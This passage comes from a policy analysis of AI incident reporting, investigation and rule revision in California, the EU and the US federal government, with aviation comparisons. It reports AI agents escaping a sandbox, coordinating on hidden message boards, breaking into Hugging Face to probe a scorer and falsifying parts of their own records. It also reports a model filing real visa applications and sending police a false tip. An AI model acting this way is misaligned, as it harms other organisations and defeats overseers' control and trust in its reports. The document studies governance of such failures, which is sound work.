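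New York and Illinois will have the same problem, even though their deadline is shorter. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the shared definition, so a 72-hour deadline would not have produced a report on any of them. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong. By September he was saying the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. Proposals to amend SB 53 have followed.

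### Why OpenAI notified the EU

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, but it still depends on harm. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
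- serious harm to property or the environment.

Fischer and Presta doubt that the intrusion at Hugging Face fits any category of serious incident, but the European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. That guidance isn't binding, but the Code of Practice supports it by setting a deadline for reporting such breaches. OpenAI notified the AI Office.

OpenAI had good reasons to report the incident even if it doubted that the law required it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. When a definition is unclear, a company with a lot to lose may report to be safe. OpenAI had also already announced the incident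 publicly, so it had little left to hide.

The notification led the AI Office to demand details from both OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during cybersecurity tests (Stegmüller, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). The Office then judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The same event had created no duty in California to send even a short statement.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the agents after they left the sandbox but before they reached another company, containment would still have failed, but none of the harms listed in the definition would have followed. Whether an incident qualifies can also depend on what the agents find. EU law treats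 the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a break-in that exposes customers' records has a stronger claim to be a serious incident than one that exposes only the answers to a test.

A second incident at OpenAI, known as "RubyGems", soon followed. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that the company did not formally report it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

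### Recorded incidents and legal duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to try to measure how often companies monitor and report, which disputes over single cases don't show. They started with 1,365 incidents and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that seemed relevant to the governance of AI systems in use. They removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480.

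A program then searched the news reports and the database's own fields for signs that someone had followed nine provisions. These came from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk management framework from the US standards agency, NIST. For example, the program treated words such as "recall" and "shutdown" as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system. It labelled each incident compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

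The researchers found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 of the AI Act in 370 of the 480 incidents (77.1%). They found no evidence of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied Article 73. Companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of all cases, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. The researchers also applied the GDPR to 219 incidents, but had too little evidence to judge 92.2% of them.

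The study does not show that 77% of these companies broke the law. It dates from May 2026, before Articles 72 and 73 started to apply, which was August 2026 at the earliest. Article 72 also covers only high-risk systems, but the researchers applied it to all 480 incidents. Reports to regulators are usually confidential, so a company might have reported an incident properly without the report appearing in the news. The researchers distinguish missing evidence from a proven breach, but they generally counted missing evidence as non-compliance under the AI Act and as "insufficient evidence" under the GDPR. The study therefore can't show that companies followed one law better than the other.

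Companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents, but 21 of those (87.5%) counted as at least partially compliant with Article 72. Of the 456 found by journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders, 24 (5.3%) did. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance, though they warn that the internally detected group is small and that well-run companies may be more likely to monitor.

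A more basic objection is that the program judged whether a company had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light. An incident that a company found through its own monitoring was therefore likely to count as compliant with the monitoring duty by definition. Most of the gap could come from this rule, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether monitoring makes companies better at their other duties.

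The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents is more useful, but it covers only publicly known incidents. A fault that a company finds and quietly repairs is unlikely to appear in a database of news stories. To learn about such faults, a government has to ask companies about them or require companies to report them.

### The White House's demand for disclosure

In October 2026 the White House asked which AI incidents must be reported, after Anthropic had told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form didn't load. The State Department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia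 police a false tip about a murder.

On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had recently set up, responded with a statement to the whole industry. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text. The leaders wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and prevent similar incidents. They added, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the statement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

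The statement has no clear legal force. It doesn't define an incident, cite a law that creates the duty or set a penalty for failing to report. It refers to an agreement that leading AI companies signed with the White House in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as nonbinding, while Trump has called it "morally binding", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system for companies.

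Companies may still take the demand seriously. The task force's leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and few companies would want to explain to them why they had not reported an event. But a company that disagreed about whether an event was an "incident" would have no definition to consult and no rule to challenge in court.

The next day, the federal standards agency (NIST) and two agencies responsible for national security and cybersecurity (NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or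 imminent risk of one. The agencies ask companies to notify the government, preserve evidence and share information publicly.

The intrusion at Hugging Face fits this definition much more easily than California's. The agents did something significant that nobody had told them to do, and they defeated OpenAI's controls. This definition doesn't require proof of deception, injury or catastrophic risk. The visa applications probably fit as well, although the model didn't hack anything.

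The guidance is voluntary, but SB 53 has an unusual provision that could make such a document binding. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and it breaks California law if it fails to meet that standard. The federal document wouldn't have to require reports to California, so the state might receive fewer of them.

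### Waiting for harm or counting near misses

A reporting trigger based on harm has advantages. Deaths and large losses are hard to hide, so a regulator can often tell when a company has failed to report. Companies know roughly what to look for, and officials receive few enough reports to read them all. But the trigger works only after the harm has occurred. As Arnold and Llerena point out, if companies must report only massive damage or loss of life, the government will usually know about it already.

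Requiring reports of near misses can give earlier warning, as the American duty to report dangerous malfunctions does for medical devices. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending AI reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Covering these stages matters for the most capable models, which companies often use internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

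A broader reporting duty would mean more reports to process. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of similar incidents at leading AI companies. If companies sent a regulator 20,000 reports a year and each took an official two hours to read and check, that would take 40,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 25 people, before anyone had investigated a case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a broader duty may burden both companies and authorities, particularly if someone has to review each report by hand. It also gives an argument for a broader duty, which is that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

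California officials have defended their threshold by saying that not every cybersecurity incident should be reportable. This is reasonable for cybersecurity in general, since companies face attempted break-ins all the time and an AI regulator would learn little from a list of stolen laptops and fraudulent emails. It is a weaker defence of the decision on Hugging Face. The federal agencies distinguish between a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, and a control incident, in which an AI system is the source. With that distinction, California could leave out ordinary cybersecurity incidents and still require a report when a developer's own model breaks into another company.

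Not every event needs the same kind of report. Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid notification for a few severe cases and let companies report many others periodically, in anonymised and combined form. They would choose reportable events by how much officials could learn from them. An unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failed safeguard could qualify even if it caused no harm. But if the totals are not published, outsiders could miss a serious problem, as they did with the FDA's unpublished summaries on surgical staplers.

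Reporting of near misses is also much harder to enforce. If an agent leaves its sandbox for ten minutes and an engineer shuts it down, the company may be the only one that knows. It also has reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer observes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help anyone suing or prosecuting it. India's guidelines propose a national AI incident database in which a report carries no threat of a penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. GovAI recommends trying out similar protection for companies that report early and honestly. The White House may also be moving toward such protection. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, says that in November the task force urged federal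 agencies to limit reporting companies' liability for at least 12 months.

Protection of this kind encourages companies to report the incidents they have found, but companies also have to look for them. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that checks its logs less often has less to report and still doesn't miss the deadline. The false murder tip in Philadelphia shows how long discovery can take. Anthropic's model sent the tip in July, the company discovered it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A reporting deadline like California's would not have shortened the time before discovery, which made up most of the delay.

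## Who investigates an AI incident

Once a company has told a government about an incident, someone still has to find out why it happened and whether it could happen elsewhere. Otherwise nobody can tell whether one company should repair something or a rule should change for all of them. The intrusion at Hugging Face had several possible causes, each with a different remedy:

| Possible cause | Suitable response |
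|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandbox had a flaw | OpenAI repairs it |
| The test included tasks that no agent could solve honestly | Developers check tests before using them |
| Training had taught the models to seek a passing score by any means | A rule on how developers train models, or test them for cheating |
| Nobody was watching the agents closely enough | A rule on monitoring during tests |

More than one party may investigate an AI incident. OpenAI conducted its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. It also invited the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved.

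### What METR and Redwood Research could see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

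The investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI chose the dates, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The agreed questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

The investigators agreed not to pursue several other questions:

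- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The agreed questions covered only one of the four possible causes in the table, the faulty test. The dates also left out important events. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

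Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned work. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although early accounts had described them as looking for the answers to the test.

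The agents also tried to hide what they had done, falsifying part of their own record in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. California decided on 10 August that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. Deception was one of the disputed conditions, but the best public evidence on it, the investigators' findings, was not published until 26 August. The findings might not have changed the decision, because the agents were trying to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

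### How far the findings can be trusted

OpenAI selected the data, so the investigators had to check for gaps. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts. They pointed this out in a draft, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

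Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one search for falsified records missed several. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, which is another reason to check the agents' work by other means. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

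OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that the investigators' worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on companies to invite them will always face this pressure.

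Investigators would need to look at training to find the root cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes two methods that METR has proposed. Investigators could search the training data for similar incidents and count them, or remove part of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, if a model trained without impossible tasks stopped cheating, that would be good evidence for a rule about training, but if it kept cheating, such a rule would miss the cause.

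A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has, or the law to require an investigation of any incident above a set level of severity.

### How aviation separates causes from blame

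The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, can examine wreckage, demand documents and question witnesses without an airline's invitation. It also decides what to investigate and publish. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, so much of the evidence exists before an investigation begins. The airline and the manufacturer usually contribute engineers, who know the aircraft well, but their lawyers and insurers aren't allowed to take part.

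The Board's task is to find the cause and prevent another accident. Under international rules, an accident investigation is not supposed to assign blame or legal liability. American law also bars using the Board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers can still use facts the investigators collected, so victims can try to prove negligence without relying on the Board's opinion about the cause.

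A regulator may take years to turn the Board's recommendation into a rule. In July 1996 a Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people. Investigators traced the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank, and that December the Board urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make fuel tanks less likely to explode. In 2008 the FAA issued a rule requiring this. Although the rule, the data and the responsible bodies are easy to identify, the feedback lag was 12 years, or 18 if the first evidence was a tank explosion on a Boeing 737 in Manila in 1990.

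A good investigation can also lead to a rule that its findings don't support. When a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, the Board found that the captain had reacted wrongly to a warning that the plane was about to stall. The FAA strengthened training for such situations in 2013. Congress had also required new airline co-pilots to generally have 1,500 hours of flying experience. The Board had not recommended that change, and both pilots in the crash had more than 1,500 hours.

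The Board's adoption rate of over 80%, which McCray and colleagues cited, covers recommendations of every kind, so it isn't the share that led to a rule change. It also doesn't measure how quickly authorities act.

Aviation handles many near misses separately from accidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

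Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence for an unintentional violation, although the aviation regulator, the FAA, can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

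### Compulsory inquiries into AI companies

No American body investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates transportation accidents. The officials who used compulsory powers in 2026 were mainly enforcing consumer protection law, so they were looking for violations as well as causes.

State attorneys general acted first. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. Such a demand matters because investigators can't study deleted logs. Alabama's attorney general ordered OpenAI to appear with documents and published the subpoena, which shows the state's questions but not OpenAI's answers (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

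California went further, opening a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaing OpenAI to learn more about the security of its models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November the state sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The laws behind these claims don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so the state could sue over an event that OpenAI had no duty to report.

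The complaint also revealed that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned of this only because the state put it in a lawsuit. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give detailed information on all the incidents it knew about. It had answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

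If that is accurate, three invited researchers saw far more of the evidence than a state with subpoena powers. They received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but unlike the attorney general, they could not sue OpenAI and had agreed not to judge its safeguards. OpenAI had obvious legal reasons to share less with the state, and aviation separates safety investigations from lawsuits partly to reduce this problem.

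The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed with formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. In each demand, which was more than 50 pages long, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relays Axios's reporting. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to compel executives to testify. If a company refuses to comply, the agency must ask a court to enforce its demand.

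These investigators differ in what they can obtain and what the public gets to see:

| Investigator | Evidence it can obtain | Main question | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | Whatever OpenAI agrees to share | What the agents did and why | A report, after OpenAI's redactions |
| California attorney general | Documents and testimony, by subpoena and through the lawsuit | Whether OpenAI broke state law | The complaint and any court records that a judge doesn't seal |
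| FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | Whether the companies deceived consumers or treated them unfairly | Often nothing unless the agency brings a case, reaches a settlement or publishes a report |
| NTSB, for air accidents | Wreckage, recordings, documents and testimony | What caused the accident and how to prevent another | A report, recommendations and much of the factual evidence |

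A lawsuit may reveal internal documents that no company would volunteer, but it may also end in a settlement before a judge decides what happened. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Even if California wins, the remedy will apply only to OpenAI and would be closer to a product action than to a rule change.

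OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This may help OpenAI in court, but it also supports a rule that covers every laboratory, because if the others have the same problem, an order against one company will leave most of it in place.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

Anthropic's October account of unintended actions by its models, including the visa applications, gives some support to OpenAI's reply. Hoefer adds that the model filed the applications in May and August, that all were incomplete, and that the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems.

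The visa applications did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but in both cases a model went from a test into a real system without anyone telling it to. An investigation confined to OpenAI could not have established that two companies had run into a similar problem with different models. METR also notes that agents from other companies have set up their own unauthorised message boards.

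A voluntary account has weaknesses because the company decides which events to include and how to explain them. It may also report the number of incidents without the total number of tests. OpenAI's 80 losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 tests and much less so in 10 million. The account also doesn't show how many incidents the company failed to notice. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the false murder tip.

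The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October could make such accounts easier to compare. Under them, a developer should reconstruct what its agents did, look for the root cause, write a report on the lessons, and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. The agencies exclude incidents that an attacker mainly caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page for an agent to read. This separates two different problems, because protecting an agent from attackers won't necessarily stop it from breaking its limits on its own.

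The agencies also ask for logs that are hard to tamper with. An investigator who relies on an agent's own record needs to know that the agent couldn't alter it, as the falsified transcripts at OpenAI show. But the practices are voluntary, and the developer still investigates itself. Although the agencies have set up channels to receive information about incidents and near misses, the document gives them no power to enter a laboratory or demand its logs.

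### Legal protection for candid reports

A candid report can help someone sue the company that wrote it, as Hoefer warned, so protection from penalties could make companies more candid. But it could also protect companies that were careless.

An example with invented figures illustrates both points. A company discovers that an agent has left its sandbox. Reporting this would cost the company $50 million in penalties and lawsuits. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out and it has to pay $100 million. Silence therefore costs $10 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would not report. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, the company would report. But each incident would then cost it $5 million instead of an expected $10 million, so it would have less reason to prevent the next one.

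If inspections raised the chance of discovery to 60%, staying silent would cost the company $60 million on average, so it would report even without protection. It would also have a stronger incentive to prevent incidents. Protection is therefore most useful where outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident, such as a near miss inside a laboratory.

California's lawsuit alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. This allegation has not been tested at trial and may be wrong. But if a prompt report had protected OpenAI from all liability, a court might never have considered the allegation.

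The aviation system avoids much of this problem because its protection is narrow. It reduces the penalty for an honest mistake but doesn't excuse an accident or a crime. It also mainly helps individuals, such as a pilot who might otherwise hide an error to keep a licence. An AI company, by contrast, chooses the safeguards and profits from releasing a model sooner. The closest equivalent for AI would be to protect engineers who report a failed safeguard, including from retaliation by their employer.

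There is still a case for giving companies some protection when they promptly report a near miss that harmed nobody outside the company. That case is much weaker when another organisation has suffered damage, or when the company had already seen the same failure and not corrected it. A law could also keep a company's report out of a lawsuit while letting victims obtain the underlying logs, much as courts exclude the NTSB's conclusions but admit the facts it gathers. The White House task force's proposal to limit reporting companies' liability will be easier to defend if it makes these distinctions.

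## Who has the power to revise AI rules

Investigators can recommend a new rule, but a body with legal authority has to adopt it. Many officials responded to the AI incidents of summer 2026, but only California's legislature could change the state's definition of a reportable incident. An authority's powers determine how quickly it can act on evidence and how much of a rule it can change.

### Four legal routes

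Governments can respond to new evidence about AI in four main ways:

| Route | Usual speed | What it can change | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Often years, sometimes months | Almost anything, including who has which powers | Public debate, votes, courts |
| Delegated rulemaking | Months to years | Only what the legislature has handed over | Consultation, court review, sometimes a veto for the legislature |
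| Revised codes or guidance | Months | The recommended way to meet existing duties | Often consultation; companies may comply in another way |
| Order against one model | Days to months | One product or company | Evidence about that product, a chance to respond, an appeal |

In delegated rulemaking, a legislature lets an agency update part of a law without a new vote. This can still be slow. The FDA already had the power to move surgical staplers into a stricter class, but took two and a half years to get from the proposal to the final rule.

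An order against one model can stop a danger quickly, but it doesn't change other developers' duties. Some governments can't issue such an order. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "power to stop", mandatory incident reporting and a legal right of access to models among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

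### Powers under the EU's AI Act

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed the EU's AI Act in 2024 and must approve most changes to it. They let the European Commission update certain parts through delegated acts, which either of them can block within three months, or six if one asks for more time. This power lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

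| Power | What may or must start it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the list of high-risk uses (Article 7) | The Commission must consider the list every year and may act on evidence of harm | None |
| Update the thresholds for general-purpose models (Article 51) | The Commission must act when technical progress makes it necessary | None |
| Send an alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel may act when it has reason to suspect a specific risk at EU level | None |
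| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The Commission may act where "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Evaluate the Act (Article 112) | Fixed dates | First major reports due in August 2028 |

The clearest way for incident reports to change a rule is through the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use if it is at least as risky as those already listed and belongs to one of eight areas, such as education or employment. It must consider whether the use has already caused harm, and the Act mentions reports and documented allegations made to national authorities as possible evidence. Suppose parents in several countries complained that software for predicting which pupils would drop out had led schools to give up on some of them. The Commission could add such software, because education is one of the eight areas. Adding chatbots that act as companions for lonely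 people would take new legislation, because none of the areas covers them.

The thresholds for general-purpose models depend on a different kind of evidence. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and places stricter duties on its developer, if training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The Commission must update this figure when it no longer reflects the state of the art, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that needed $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations would need only $10^{24}$ three years later:

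$$\frac{2.7 \times 10^{25}}{3^3} = 10^{24}$$

The later model would be just as capable but well below the threshold. The Commission can place an individual model under the stricter duties because of its abilities or its number of users, without waiting for a new threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The scientific panel, which can have up to 60 independent experts, can formally alert the Commission to concerns about a model without waiting for a company to report an incident. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The panel can't give orders, but the Commission may respond by demanding information from the developer or evaluating the model.

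The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026. It can demand safeguards if its own evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses to comply. The Act specifies what evidence the Commission needs to demand safeguards but not what it needs to order a recall, even though a recall is much more drastic. A recall would also be of little use against a model that has never been on the market, like one of the two models behind the intrusion at Hugging Face.

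None of these powers lets the Commission rewrite the Act's definition of a serious incident. It can publish guidance on how it interprets the definition, as it did when it included cybersecurity breaches, but a court could disagree.

The scheduled evaluations cover more of the Act. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas, and by August 2029 it must report on the Act as a whole. Further reports follow every four years. The Commission must propose amendments if it finds them necessary, and Parliament and the Council then decide. An incident doesn't bring these dates forward. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting system doesn't require an independent investigation of an incident, so the evaluations may depend heavily on what companies say about their own failures.

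### What evidence lay behind the 2026 amendments

The main changes to the AI Act have so far come through ordinary legislation. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and the amending regulation followed in July 2026, weeks before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the main requirements to December 2027 for the uses on the high-risk list and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It also softened some duties, for instance by replacing a compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance.

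The Commission justified the delay with evidence that Europe wasn't ready. The technical standards for companies were late, some member states had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules, and businesses had complained about the cost. This was a fair argument for postponement, since a company can't easily build a product to an unfinished standard. But the evidence did not come from monitoring AI systems in use, and it couldn't show whether the high-risk rules were too strict or too weak, because those rules had not started to apply. The Commission also estimated how much businesses would save but did not carry out a full impact assessment, so there was less evidence on how the delay might harm the people the rules were meant to protect.

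The delay will also leave the Commission with less evidence. If the evaluation dates stay the same, the report due in August 2028 will draw on only eight months of experience with the rules for listed uses and none with the rules for AI in products, which start to apply that same month.

However, one change in the same regulation came from evidence of use. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Commission's proposal, made two months earlier, did not deal with such images. Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that produce them. The feedback lag was about seven months.

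This was extremely fast for EU legislation, partly because lawmakers could add the ban to a bill they already wanted to pass before August. A similar deadline had helped the US drug safety reforms of 2007. The evidence on Grok came from public complaints and journalism rather than the AI Act's own reporting system.

### SB 53's review clauses

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, his office promised "responsiveness" because the state's technology department would recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025). Two clauses in the law provide for regular reviews, but neither covers the problem that the intrusion at Hugging Face exposed.

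One clause requires the emergency office to produce an anonymised report each year. The text on Counsel Stack limits this report to critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The office doesn't consider the intrusion a critical safety incident, so the report doesn't have to mention the event that revealed the weakness in the definition. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The yearly report doesn't have to cover these summaries, even if they show that many companies are struggling to control their agents.

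According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the technology department must advise the legislature by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These terms determine which companies and models the law covers. For example, a frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the department could advise lowering that figure. The law doesn't require the department to advise on the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what the companies must report.

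Neither body can rewrite these definitions itself. On incident reporting, the emergency office can make regulations only to designate a federal standard as an alternative to the state's. Even if the office designated the broader federal guidance on "control incidents", a developer that preferred to report fewer kinds of event could keep using California's definition.

An earlier version of the bill would have delegated more power, letting the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers replaced this power with yearly advice from the technology department in order to address opponents' concerns. Even the original power wouldn't have solved the problem of 2026, because the attorney general could have changed which developers the law covered but not which incidents they had to report.

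Other changes in the same round of amendments mattered more. Lawmakers limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that caused harm, dropped independent audits, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken the bill.

After the intrusion, a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." That is true only in that officials must regularly give lawmakers advice and information. The legislature still has to pass a new law to make any changes, as it would without the review clauses.

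### California's response to the intrusion

California's politicians did not wait for the first scheduled review:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, and OpenAI says its models were responsible | None |
| 10 August | The emergency office tells an Assembly hearing that SB 53 did not require a report | None |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | None |
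| By September | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent checks of AI | New laws |
| 18 September | Newsom orders state agencies to recommend changes to the law and speed up work on the two new ones | Binds the agencies, not AI companies |
| 27 October | Lawmakers promise a package of bills at another Assembly hearing | None |
| 16 November | The attorney general sues OpenAI | A court case against one company |
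| 18 November | The state publishes its recommendations | None until lawmakers act |
| 1 December | Newsom says four lawmakers have drafted bills and that a second order will follow | None yet |

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When a law produces no reports, lawmakers have little way to tell whether nothing serious has happened, companies are ignoring the law, or the definition is too narrow.

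OpenAI's request came less than two weeks later. The company had once opposed SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls it the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, meaning cases in which a model's conduct could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well, but it probably wouldn't cover the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia, or the visa applications filed through a government website, because neither required getting past any security controls.

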